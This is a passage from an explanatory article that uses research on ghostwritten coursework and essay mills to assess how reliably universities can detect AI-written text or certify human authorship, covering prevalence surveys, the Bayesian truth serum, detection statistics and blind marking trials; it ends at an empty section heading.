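# What research on ghostwritten coursework predicts about certifying human authorship against AI

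## Contract cheating, AI text and what it means to certify an author

Contract cheating occurs when a student has a third party complete work and then submits it for credit as their own, whether or not anyone is paid. The third party may be an essay mill (a business that sells assignments written to order), a freelancer on an auction site, a private tutor, a sister or a flatmate. Universities have tried to stop contract cheating for about twenty years, and their main difficulty has been that bought essays are usually original. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, students have also been able to get original text from a language model, and the difficulty has spread to journals, courts and companies that pay people to write. All of them want good grounds for stating that a human wrote a text, and often for stating which human.

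### From term-paper mills to RentACoder

Draper and Newton (2017), in *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating?*, describe contract cheating as a relationship between a student, a university and a third party whose input the university does not permit. The third party must contribute enough to leave "reasonable doubt as to whose work the assessment represents". In the 1970s, before the practice was called contract cheating, "term paper mills" were selling papers on university campuses, some from stock and some written to order.

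The computer scientists Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster coined the term "contract cheating". For *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?* (2006), they monitored RentACoder, a website where clients posted programming jobs and contractors bid for them. They checked the requests by hand and judged 12.3% to be student coursework. That is a share of one site's postings, not of students who buy work. Of the 236 cheaters they identified, only 8.1% had posted a single request and over half had posted between two and seven. They concluded that the practice was becoming habitual. However, some accounts seemed to belong to agencies passing on work for many students, so a long posting history did not always come from one student cheating repeatedly.

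By 2008, Clarke and Lancaster had examined over 4,000 suspicious items and traced more than 1,000 assignments to their source. Their paper that year, *The Private Life of an Assignment*, describes the usual route, in which a lecturer sets the task, the student posts it on an auction site, a contractor does it for a fee, and the student hands in the result. Less commonly, contractors re-posted the job almost at once, sometimes on the same site. Some students also ordered two different solutions, one for a friend, so that the lecturer would not notice.

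The definition of contract cheating covered only paid contractors in 2006 but has since widened. ENAI's *Contract Cheating* (2022), a glossary entry from the European Network for Academic Integrity, includes any undeclared or unauthorised third party, paid or not. TEQSA's *Good Practice Note* (2026), from the Australian higher-education regulator, does the same, listing family members and acquaintances as well as unauthorised file-sharing sites and stand-ins for examinations. Surveys that count unpaid help report more contract cheating than surveys that ask only about purchases, so any prevalence figure has to be read alongside its definition. The wider definition is the useful one for certifying authorship, because an essay written by a student's brother is not the student's own work even if it was free.

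Lancaster recalls in an interview, The VICTVS Podcast's *Contract Cheating* (2025), that hardly anyone took up the subject for about ten years. Then, in late 2014, Australian newspapers exposed MyMaster, an essay mill with customers at many of the country's institutions, and the regulator asked the 17 providers named in the affair to show what they were doing about it. The journalists had obtained the firm's records, and the students were identified from a customer list rather than from anything in their essays.

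### Original work with no source to match

Text-matching software such as Turnitin compares a submission with a store of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and marks the passages they share. A person then decides whether the overlap is plagiarism. This method depends on finding a source, and work written to order has none. Lancaster and Clarke (2007) noted in *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* that the software would therefore miss such work.

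Work bought from an essay bank, which sells ready-made pieces, is an exception, because the text may already be in the database by the time a second buyer submits it. Medway et al. (2018) distinguish these banks from essay mills, which commission each piece from a ghostwriter. A mill that does what it advertises avoids this risk, so it can keep a "plagiarism-free" guarantee. Draper and Newton, looking back on their earlier review of essay-writing companies registered in the UK, report that every one offered some form of this guarantee.

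Lancaster goes further and says that students turned to contractors because plagiarism detection was improving. This first-hand recollection has some value, but nobody measured the shift at the time, and the campus essay mills of the 1970s were in business long before universities had detection software. Better detection probably enlarged a market that already existed.

Text from a language model evades the same software for the same reason. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, with some randomness in each choice, so asking the same question twice produces two different essays, neither of which has an original in a database. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026), in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, place contract cheating and generative AI in one history of technological disruptions and attribute the growth of the essay trade partly to higher education's reliance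 on unsupervised work as evidence of learning. If they are right, the weakness lies in what universities infer from a finished text, and AI only makes that weakness harder to ignore by making ghostwriting cheaper.

### Three claims about a text

People arguing about AI and authorship tend to conflate three claims. The origin claim is that a machine produced the text or, on a certificate, that a human did. The authorship claim is that a particular named person wrote it. The knowledge claim is that this person has the knowledge the text displays.

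Suppose a student types an essay that a friend dictates. A perfect AI-text detector would rightly pass it, because a human produced the text. The student did not write it in any sense a university cares about, although a keystroke log would show the student typing every word. Whether the student understands the essay is a separate question. They might not understand it at all, or they might understand it rather well after an hour of taking it down. If the friend were instead reading out a chatbot's answer, the text would no longer be human in origin, but the keystroke log would look the same.

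Software researchers already treat detecting machine text and identifying which author wrote a given portion of a document as separate tasks, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other. *Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity* (2026) includes both among the four tasks it covers.

A degree mostly certifies knowledge. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that assessment allows a university to certify to society that a student has achieved particular outcomes, and that cheating matters mainly because it undermines this inference. An assessment that prevents some students from showing their ability undermines it too. Ansari (2026) takes up the argument in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* and proposes that universities stop asking whether a human produced the work and instead ask what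 the assessment establishes about the student. This is good advice for a university, which can call the student in and ask questions. It is less useful to a company buying human-written text as data, which may not care what the writer knows and is paying only for the claim that a human wrote the text.

### When some help is allowed

The claim that a student is the author of their coursework was never precise. In a House of Lords debate in January 2017 on a proposed law against essay mills, Baroness Goldie asked whether a student who can afford a tutor has an unfair advantage, and where one would draw the line. Proofreading raises the same question. Draper and Newton propose asking whether the work could still reasonably be considered the student's. This test works well enough for clear cases, such as a purchased dissertation or a corrected comma.

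AI editing falls in between, and many institutions now allow some of it. Ansari coded 55 policy documents and found that 24 permit AI within limits by default, 14 leave the decision to teaching staff and only four prohibit it; 31 define named categories of use. The sample leans towards the UK, includes about ten publisher or editorial policies and covers only stated policy, which may differ from what students do. *It's OK Because* (2026), a paper on how students justify their use of AI, reports that some studies define AI cheating as handing in generated work as one's own, while others treat it as a matter of degree. Times Higher Education's *Universities need to ‘redefine cheating’ in age of AI* (2025) reports on a student survey that found a blurred line between academic support and misconduct.

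A student might draft an argument in clumsy English and have a model rewrite every sentence, so that the argument is still the student's but most of the wording is not. A comparison with the student's earlier essays might well show a mismatch, as might an AI detector flag the text, and both results could be correct about the wording even though the student had broken no rule. Oravec (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Implications for Academic Cheating*, would call the dishonest version of this "misattributed co-authorship", which places the fault in the credit the student takes rather than in the collaboration. That credit is difficult to apportion because, as Oravec observes, once a writer and a model have taken turns at a text and revised each other's sentences, it is hard to separate their contributions. So "she wrote it" has come to mean something like "she wrote it with no more help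 than the rules allowed", and nobody can check that without knowing the rules.

### The reliability of a flag and of a clearance

Any test of authorship makes two kinds of mistake, and how much they matter depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of bought or AI-written texts that the test flags. Specificity is the share of texts written by their named author that it does not flag, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. The base rate is the share of all tested texts that were not written by their named author.

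A flag is a result saying that the text is not the named author's. To find its reliability, count the flags that are right and divide by all the flags:

Reliability of a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A clearance is a result saying that nothing suspicious turned up. Its reliability is the share of clearances that are right:

Reliability of a clearance = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate)

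Accusations depend on a test's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, while certificates of human authorship depend on its negative predictive value, the share of its clearances that are correct. The two values can differ widely for the same test, and published accuracy figures often include neither.

Before any test, the odds that a text is not the work of its named author are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and a clearance multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. The strength of a flag therefore depends mainly on a low false positive rate, and the strength of a clearance on the test missing little. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for a flag. A university afraid of accusing innocent students will set it high, which flags fewer of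 them but lets more ghostwritten work through. A cut-off chosen to make accusations safe is therefore poorly suited to certifying authorship, because each clearance is weaker evidence than it would be at a lower setting.

As the base rate rises, flags become more reliable and clearances less reliable, even if the software stays the same. When the base rate is very low, nearly every clearance is right, but this would be true even of a test that flagged texts at random. Its clearances would be right at a rate of exactly one minus the base rate, which was known before testing. A clearance should therefore be judged by how far it improves on that figure. Lancaster told The VICTVS Podcast that most universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. A flag that is right less than about half the time therefore cannot prove a case by itself.

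The formulas must also be applied to the right claim. An AI-text detector flags a human ghostwriter's work only as often as it flags any other human's, and only by mistake. If a university treats an unflagged result as support for the claim that the student wrote the essay, it must also count every essay bought from a person in the base rate, and the detector's sensitivity to those essays is no better than its false positive rate.

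### Ghostwriting as a forecast

Institutions can certify authorship in several ways, which support different claims. Markers can look for signs that a text is not the student's. Authorship verification compares a disputed text with known writing by the same person, usually through stylometry, the statistical measurement of style. An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into the output for a matching test to detect. A provenance record, such as a version history, a keystroke log or a signed file credential, is evidence of how the text was made. An attestation is a person's signed statement that they wrote it. In a viva, an oral examination, the person answers questions about the work. Secure assessment controls who does the work and with what help.

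Several of these methods have a record against human ghostwriters, and that record can be read as a prediction about AI text, since the problem is the same even though the writer and the price differ. The prediction depends on why each method worked or failed. Text matching failed because ghostwritten work was original. AI text is original too, so text matching should also fail against it, and it has. A viva tests the student regardless of who wrote the essay, so it should reveal about generated work what it revealed about bought work. Other successes depended on the ghostwriter being a particular person with a particular computer. TEQSA's list of detection methods includes the hidden data in a word-processor file, which can help show whether a document was composed there or copied in from elsewhere, but a student who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves a file with a more ordinary history.

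An essay mill charges money and takes at least a few hours, and Lancaster describes firms that ask customers for copies of their identity documents and students who were later blackmailed. A chatbot answers in seconds for little or no money, and no human writer is involved who might bear a grudge. More students will therefore probably use chatbots, and by the formulas, this higher base rate makes an accusation easier to sustain and a certificate harder to sustain.

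The comparison between ghostwritten coursework and AI text may mislead in two ways. First, a handful of models write for millions of people, so detection software may be able to learn a shared style, which it never could with essay mills because they use many ghostwriters with different habits. Second, the operator of a language model could mark everything the model writes, if it chose to or a law required it, whereas an essay mill has every reason to keep its work unrecognisable.

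## How many students submit bought work, and how few are caught

The reliability of a flag or a clearance depends on the base rate, which no university can observe directly. Researchers have mostly estimated the rate of contract cheating by asking students whether they have done it. In 2018 Philip Newton, Draper's co-author on the legal paper, published a review that pooled these surveys.

### What students admit

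Newton searched Google Scholar for English-language surveys that asked students whether they had paid someone else to do all or part of an assignment. The search turned up 71 samples from 65 studies, dating from 1978 to 2016, with 54,514 participants. Of these, 1,919 (3.52%) said yes. In seven samples, all from 2009 or earlier, nobody admitted to it. In ten others more than 20% did, and nine of those ten dated from 2009 or later. In samples from 2014 onwards, 15.7% said yes, which Newton extrapolated to 31 million students worldwide.

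Newton had doubts about the rise in contract cheating. In 67 of the samples, Newton could also extract the rate of the most common form of misconduct of any kind. That rate had risen too, and its slope did not differ significantly from the one for contract cheating. Students may have been cheating more in general, or admitting to it more. The trend is also hard to interpret because most of the larger studies came from North America, while the more recent ones, including those with high rates, came from elsewhere.

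The sampling was poor. Fifty of the 71 samples were made up of volunteers. Newton could calculate or estimate a response rate for only 39 samples, and across those, only 5.86% of the students approached had responded. For 38 samples, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers were anonymous. Newton argues that students who buy essays are the least likely to fill in a survey about cheating, so the true rate is probably higher than the admitted one. That is plausible for any single university, but the true rate across universities could still be below the recent average of 15.7%, because a few samples from places with a lot of cheating could have raised that average.

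A much larger survey from the end of the same period gave far lower figures. Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Contract cheating: A survey of Australian university students*, had 14,086 responses from eight universities in late 2016, about 4.4% of the students there. They asked about seven kinds of outsourcing without telling students which ones counted as cheating. Their headline figure for contract cheating is 5.78%, but this covers five behaviours, and the most common of the five was helping someone else in an exam. The figure changes a great deal with the definition:

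| What the student admitted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Giving a completed assignment to someone else, for any reason | 27.2% |
| Any of the five cheating behaviours, exams included | 5.78% |
| Obtaining an assignment in order to submit it | 2.2% |
| Obtaining one and then submitting it | about 1.5% (196 students) |
| Obtaining one in exchange for money | about 0.3% (38 students) |

The 1.5% figure is the relevant one for anyone testing coursework, because it leaves out exam cheating such as whispering answers. The 27.2% is harder to interpret because Bretag and colleagues did not ask what the recipients did with the work. Some of them presumably submitted it as their own.

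Buying also varies with the kind of institution. The same project surveyed independent colleges too, and ANZAM's *Contract Cheating A Circle of Paid and Unpaid Friends* (2019) reports that students there used paid professional services more than university students, who mostly turned to friends, family and peers. A survey that covers both groups will therefore report more buying than one of universities alone.

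### Paying for honest answers

A student who has bought an essay gains nothing by admitting it in a survey. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way of rewarding honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what percentage of other respondents will give each answer. The researcher then scores the answers:

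Score of an answer = log (share of respondents who gave it ÷ average share that respondents predicted for it)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a separate term rewards accurate predictions. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group expected, even if few people gave it.

The method relies on people treating their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a student has bought an essay and believes that 20% of students have done so. The student expects the others, most of whom have not bought one, to guess lower, bringing the group's average prediction to about 8%. The student therefore expects "yes" to score log(20/8), or about 0.92 in natural logarithms, and "no" to score log(80/92), or about −0.14, so admitting the purchase should score higher. Another student has never bought an essay, believes that 5% have, and expects the buyers' higher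 guesses to pull the average up to 6%. This student should expect about −0.18 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no", so the truthful answer again scores higher. Respondents need not follow the arithmetic as long as they believe that truthful answers earn more.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) write in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the critical assumption is a link between people's own answers and their estimates of others' answers. Australian students seem to satisfy it. *Contract cheating: a survey of Australian university staff* (Harper, Bretag and colleagues, 2018) reports that 47.8% of the students who admitted cheating thought that between 61% and 100% of all students had done something similar. Among the other students, the largest group (48.3%) put it at 11% to 40%. The theory's other assumptions, that everybody starts from the same beliefs and updates them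 by Bayes' rule, are shakier. Truth-telling is also only one of several stable ways for a group to behave under the theory.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method on claims they could check. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of them made up. People competing for a $25 bonus based on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items, even when they were also paid ten cents for every item they said they recognised. In a later experiment, the scoring worked better than a signed oath to tell the truth, which suggests that attestations of authorship may not work well.

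Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, surveyed 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent providers. They donated a dollar to charity for each student who took part, and told half of the students that more truthful answers would bring a larger donation. That half admitted to submitting ghostwritten work 2.46 times as often as those given ordinary instructions.

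Curtis and colleagues then combined the admissions with students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat and how many cheats would admit it. If 5% admit to buying essays and students think only half of buyers would admit it, the implied rate is 10%. The researchers estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit assignments and 11.4% submit pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites. Curtis, the lead researcher, calls these estimates conservative in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, an article for general readers, and adds that more than 95% of such students are never caught.

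The 7.9% estimate deserves some caution. Curtis says that admissions without the incentive were much the same as in earlier surveys, which had found about 2%. Multiplying 2% by 2.46 gives roughly 5%, so the rest of the estimate depends on students' guesses about one another, which tend to be high. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021) reports that the incentive made little difference to admissions of file-sharing, and that Curtis attributes this to students finding file-sharing more acceptable and so having less to hide.

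A more serious problem is that the truth serum may make people more careful about what they claim without making them readier to confess. In *Does Truth Pay?*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal approves before the researchers collect any data), Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people online how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected people under the truth serum to agree more, but those people agreed less. Weaver and Prelec's success had also consisted of people saying yes less often. However, Curtis cites an American study in which three times as many researchers admitted falsifying data when they had an incentive to be truthful. It seems reasonable to treat 2% as a minimum for Australia and 8% as a plausible estimate that still needs confirming by another method.

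### From a suspicion to a recorded case

The MyMaster records partly revealed one essay mill's customer list. Curtis puts the students in that scandal at less than 0.2% of enrolments even at the worst-affected universities, which is at most a tenth of the share who admit to contract cheating in surveys. However, one firm's customers are only part of the market. Most cases have to begin with a marker who notices something.

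Harper and colleagues surveyed 1,147 teaching staff at eight Australian universities and found that 67.6% had at some point suspected that a student had not written a submitted assignment. Of these, about 40% had suspected it more than five times. They usually based their suspicions on what they knew of the student, with 70.6% citing academic ability and 62.2% citing language ability. Nearly half also cited a high text-matching score, which is surprising because bought work is supposed to be original. Harper and colleagues suggest that some bought essays share passages with material already online. The survey does not measure how often these suspicions were right, but blind marking trials address that question.

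Only 55.8% of the staff who had suspected outsourcing said they typically referred it to whoever decides misconduct cases. Another 7.7% ignored it, and the rest dealt with it themselves through a warning, a resubmission or a lower mark. Among those who did not usually refer, 57.1% said this kind of cheating was impossible to prove, 24.3% said pursuing it took too long and 22.1% said senior managers did not support them. They may have been too pessimistic about proof, since 150 of the 431 staff who had referred cases said the university had upheld at least 90% of them. Another 143 had never learned what happened.

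Even an upheld case may go unrecorded. Only a quarter of staff said that the usual outcome included an entry in the university's misconduct database, though some may not have known what administrators filed. In the same survey, 10% of staff said they had engaged in contract cheating as students, compared with 5.78% of current students. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap may also reflect willingness to admit cheating, since an established lecturer has less to fear from doing so.

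A case is counted only after somebody has suspected the work, reported it, proved the case and filed it. A change at any of these steps alters the count, even if students behave exactly as before. Deakin University's *2024 Deakin student academic integrity report* attributes a substantial rise in detected contract cheating to new technology for finding it at scale. Breaches fell at the University of Sydney in 2024, but the university's *Academic integrity* page says its integrity office suspects under-detection and under-reporting. Noise at UNSW's *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* reports that plagiarism and misconduct cases at UNSW rose by 43% that year. Student honesty is unlikely to have changed so differently at two universities in the same city. At a small institution, a single incident can noticeably change the total. The University of Otago's adviser on academic integrity told the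 Otago Daily Times for *Cheating, collusion hits over 100 cases* that two incidents largely explained the rise in 2025.

The official figures for AI have the same weakness. For The Guardian's *Revealed*, published in June 2025, reporters sent freedom-of-information requests to 155 UK universities, and 131 replied. *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025), an account of the findings by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reports nearly 7,000 confirmed cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Confirmed plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 to 15.2 over the same period, and some students had probably switched from copying to generating text with AI.

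Universities also handle suspected cases differently. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports that Queen Mary, University of London, had 89 suspected AI cases in 2023–24 and penalised all of them. The University of Glasgow had 130 and had so far penalised 78, with some investigations still open. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions. Where cases depend on admissions, the number of proven cases partly reflects how many students confess.

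### Using AI and submitting its text

Surveys find much higher rates of AI use than of bought work, but most of the use they count is not cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, with sponsorship from Kortext, which sells study software. It found that 95% used AI for something and 94% had used it in preparing assessed work. The most common use in assessed work was getting an explanation of a concept, at 61%. A quarter had edited AI-generated text before putting it into assessed work, 17% had edited generated text with a digital tool, and 12% had included generated text directly. Students could choose several answers, so these shares cannot be added together.

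The share of students who say they include AI text directly rose from 3% in the 2024 edition to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, while the share who consider this acceptable rose from 3% to 6% to 15%. Some of the increase in admissions may therefore come from students who now consider it acceptable or whose lecturers now allow it. The 94% figure is useless as a base rate for misconduct, but it would be closer to the right rate for a company that wanted text made without any AI help. For a company that objects only to generated wording, the 12% is a better starting point, though it counts students, not pieces of work, and comes from asking them directly.

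Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, asked about cheating indirectly, using a list experiment. One group of students saw six harmless statements, such as one about wearing glasses, and reported only how many were true of them, not which ones. Another group did the same with a seventh statement added, that they had used AI to cheat on an assessment in the past 12 months. If the first group averages 2.5 and the second 2.7, about 20% of the second group must have counted the seventh statement as true.

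Newton used this method to estimate that 21.9% of UK undergraduates beyond their first year had cheated with AI, but only 8.9% said so when asked directly. In a Vietnamese study that Newton followed closely, the figures were 23.7% and 9.6%. In both countries the indirect figure is about two and a half times the direct one, almost exactly the ratio that Curtis and colleagues found for bought essays. The match must be partly luck, because the standard error on Newton's 21.9% is 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 35%. But the indirect estimates are higher than the direct ones, as one would expect from the ghostwriting surveys.

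The list experiment cannot show what students mean by cheating, because Newton left the definition to them. A further 9.4% of those asked directly said they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating. One student used AI to turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another had a chatbot produce an essay plan and said this was not cheating. Yet 85% of the students said they knew their university's rules.

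### An uncertain base rate

Newton's survey and the Guardian's count cover roughly the same year in the same country. For every 1,000 students, universities confirmed about five cases of AI cheating, while about 89 students admitted it directly and perhaps 219 had done it by their own definition. The comparison is rough because Newton's sample excluded first-years and came from a paid online panel, but no adjustment for that would close the gap. The evidence on ghostwriting suggests that both admitted and recorded use of AI will continue to understate actual use, recorded use by far more. Changes in recorded use will also reflect what universities do as much as what students do.

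These figures also can't be used directly as base rates for a detector, because they are percentages of students, not of submitted texts. Of the Australian students who said how often they had obtained an assignment to submit, 79% had done it only once or twice. If 7.9% of students each buy two essays over a degree with 30 pieces of coursework, about 0.5% of submitted texts are bought. AI makes repeated cheating cheaper. If 22% of students cheat on one assignment in eight, the base rate is about 3%, and if they cheat on every assignment, it is 22%.

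Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Those three base rates give very different results:

| Share of texts not by their named author | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 55% | 99.4% |
| 22% | 92% | 94.6% |

In the first row, a university that acted on a flag alone would accuse five innocent students for every guilty one. In the last row, most accusations would be correct, but about one clearance in 18 would certify work that the student did not write. A university cannot work out from the available surveys which row applies to it, and the answer probably differs between a first-year essay and a dissertation. The answer also depends on which texts the university tests. If essays that look wrong to a lecturer are more likely to be someone else's work, a lecturer who checks only those essays will face a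 higher base rate than in the class as a whole.

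## Whether readers can tell: the blind marking trials

Several researchers have tested how often markers' suspicions are right by buying assignments and giving them to experienced markers. Because the researchers bought the assignments, they know that no student wrote them.

### Markers who had no warning

For *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (2016), Lines ordered two 2,000-word history essays from each of 13 websites, one at undergraduate level and one at master's level. Three academics graded all 26. Lines explains in an article for general readers, Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*, that the academics believed they were grading real students' papers as a check on consistency. None of them suspected a ghostwriter. Based on the average of their marks, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and seven of the 13 master's essays passed. Times Higher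 Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016) reports that the essays cost between A$166 and A$713, and that one at each level earned a high distinction.

The essays contained plenty of clues that they were ghostwritten. Some title pages still had blank prompts for the student's details. Some writers had used American English against instructions, or had swapped words through a thesaurus until the sentences made no sense. Of the 26 essays, 24 had referencing errors and only nine followed the instructions Lines had given. A marker thinking about ghostwriters might have been suspicious of any of these, but students also forget to fill in title pages and get their references wrong.

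For *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) bought two final-year assignments on branding. They paid £250 for one promised to be an upper second and £370.50 for one promised to be a first. Ten academics who taught brand management at different institutions graded both, knowing they were helping with research but not what it was about. Their marks ranged from 40 to 75 for the cheaper assignment and from 50 to 85 for the more expensive one, with both averaging about 60. They criticised the cheaper one for not directly answering the question, but nobody concluded that a student had not written it.

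Neither study asked markers to look for bought work, so "none detected" means only that no marker volunteered a suspicion. Only 13 markers produced the two studies' 98 readings of bought assignments, and silence from all 13 would not be very surprising even if one marker in five were inclined to speak up. These markers also had less reason to voice a suspicion than a lecturer has, because they were grading strangers' work for a researcher and had no student to report.

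### Markers told to look

Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith at Deakin University in Australia ran the first trial that directly asked markers to identify bought work. Seven experienced markers each read the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought, and flagged those they thought were bought. They flagged 62% of the bought assignments (sensitivity, with a 95% interval of 46% to 76%) and left 96% of the others unflagged (specificity).

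Deakin University's *Buyer beware* (2017) reports that markers most often flagged an assignment because it did not address the question, had structural problems, ignored instructions, left out key sections or made poor use of psychological theory. Medway and colleagues' markers had also noticed a failure to address the question, but attributed it to a weak student. The warning seems to have changed how markers interpreted such faults more than whether they noticed them.

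The same researchers then ran a larger trial, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). They bought 48 assignments from 13 websites, giving the sellers the same instructions and marking criteria that students received. The 15 markers worked on first-year marketing, first-year genetics, second-year psychology or third-year nutrition, and most were doctoral students who had marked on the same unit for several semesters. Each judged 20 assignments, attended a three-hour workshop, and then judged 20 new ones, for a total of 600 decisions. Each batch of 20 again contained six bought assignments and 14 that students had volunteered.

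For the workshop, the researchers picked four assignments per unit that had caused the most mistakes in the first round, including at least one real and one bought. They did not tell the markers why they had chosen these. Markers from the same unit sat together and spent 20 minutes on each assignment, arguing about whether it was bought and noting possible signs that it was. The researchers then told them the answer, and the group revised its notes. In the last hour, each group wrote a shared list of indicators, which the researchers typed up and emailed to the group before the second round.

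Sensitivity rose from 58% to 82%, a statistically significant improvement. Specificity rose from 83% to 87%, which could easily be chance. Results varied widely between subjects. The marketing markers caught four out of 12 bought assignments before the workshop and all 12 after it, when they also made no mistakes on genuine work, but there were only two of them.

The trial had no control group that judged both batches without attending the workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from practice in the first round or from an easier second batch. The researchers also had to assume that the volunteered assignments were the students' own. Bought work may have been easier to spot in the trial than in ordinary marking, because the students who volunteered may have been unusually conscientious and because real customers can correct a bought essay before submitting it, for example by adding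 theorists from the lectures.

The researchers chose not to publish the lists of indicators because the lists varied more than they agreed from one subject to another, the evidence for any single sign was thin, and essay mills could have used them to improve the essays they sell. Deakin University (2018) did give one example in its guidance for markers. Students had to apply psychological theories of development, but the sellers used medical ones. Markers need to know the course to spot that mistake, and a general guide to suspicious essays cannot give them that knowledge.

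### What a marker's suspicion is worth

In the larger trial, 30% of the assignments were bought. That is far more than any university is likely to receive, but the researchers needed a high share to measure sensitivity with so few markers. The next table applies the markers' sensitivity and specificity to that share and to two lower ones, 7.9% and 0.5%. The first is Curtis and colleagues' estimate of the share of students who have bought assignments, and the second is the share of texts that this might amount to.

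| Share of work that is bought | Marker | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right | Share right if everything is cleared unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Before the workshop | 59% | 82% | 70% |
| 30% | After the workshop | 73% | 92% | 70% |
| 7.9% | Before the workshop | 23% | 96% | 92% |
| 7.9% | After the workshop | 35% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.5% | Before the workshop | 2% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
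| 0.5% | After the workshop | 3% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

If 79 of 1,000 assignments were bought, untrained markers would flag about 46 of those and 157 honest ones. After the workshop, they would flag 65 bought assignments and 120 honest ones. Because the 7.9% is a share of students, not assignments, the true figures for flags are probably lower and may be closer to those in the bottom two rows.

The workshop mainly reduced misses, so it improved the reliability of clearances more than that of accusations. The odds that an assignment was bought fall by half when an untrained marker clears it, and to about a fifth of their original level when a trained marker does. Specificity in the pilot was 96%, so even with 62% sensitivity, a flag would be right 57% of the time at the 7.9% base rate. Specificity in the larger trial was 83%, and this difference matters more to an accused student than the whole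 effect of the workshop. It is too large to put down to chance, and nobody has explained it.

Markers outside a trial sometimes know more about the student. The Deakin researchers removed students' names, whereas lecturers in the Australian staff survey mostly based their suspicions on what they knew of a student's ability and English. A lecturer teaching a seminar of 20 might therefore do better than these figures suggest, though one marking 300 anonymous scripts would not. Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019) piloted software meant to supply some of this background by comparing a submission with the student's earlier work (*Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*).

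### Covert AI answers in a real examination

If these results carry over to AI, readers who have no warning should miss nearly all generated text. Readers who know to look should catch more of it, with some false accusations, and should improve with practice.

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these under unusually realistic conditions in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. In summer 2023, they used 33 invented student accounts to sit take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, submitting 63 answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The answers made up about 5% of the scripts on five modules. They barely edited the answers, removing reference lists and adding some formatting to the essays. The markers did not know about the test.

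Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%) for misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in only two cases. With so few scripts, the true rate of flagging could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the AI answers scored about five percentage points higher than the students' answers, and only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI mark on their module. The three AI essays on the one final-year module did worse than most students' work, but three is too few to conclude much from.

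These markers had more reason to be suspicious than those who read for Lines or for Medway and colleagues. ChatGPT was in the news every day, the school had discussed it in meetings, and the school's standard advice on misconduct was to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered untaught material or cited irrelevant sources. Some markers had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare the results. General awareness of AI therefore helps markers much less than a direct instruction to sort scripts into two groups. However, the test counted only suspicions that markers reported, and some of the Reading markers, like many of the Australian staff, may have had doubts they did not report.

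The Reading test also gives no false positive rate, because some of the real students had presumably used AI too, and Scarfe and colleagues could not know which.

Readers who don't report AI text may still react to it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI writing but did not check for it. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each essay that a commercial detector classified as AI-written was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for around 400 other variables. Some unmeasured difference between applicants could explain part of this. But when five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays for the researchers, they gave lower marks to those they believed were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality.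 Unspoken suspicion is arguably worse for an honest applicant than a formal accusation, because the applicant never learns of it and so cannot answer it.

Outside universities, people seem to suspect even less. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 647 people considered messages in four imagined situations. Those who had no information about AI use formed positive impressions of the sender, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves. According to *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), they assumed a person had written the message.

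### When readers know to look for AI

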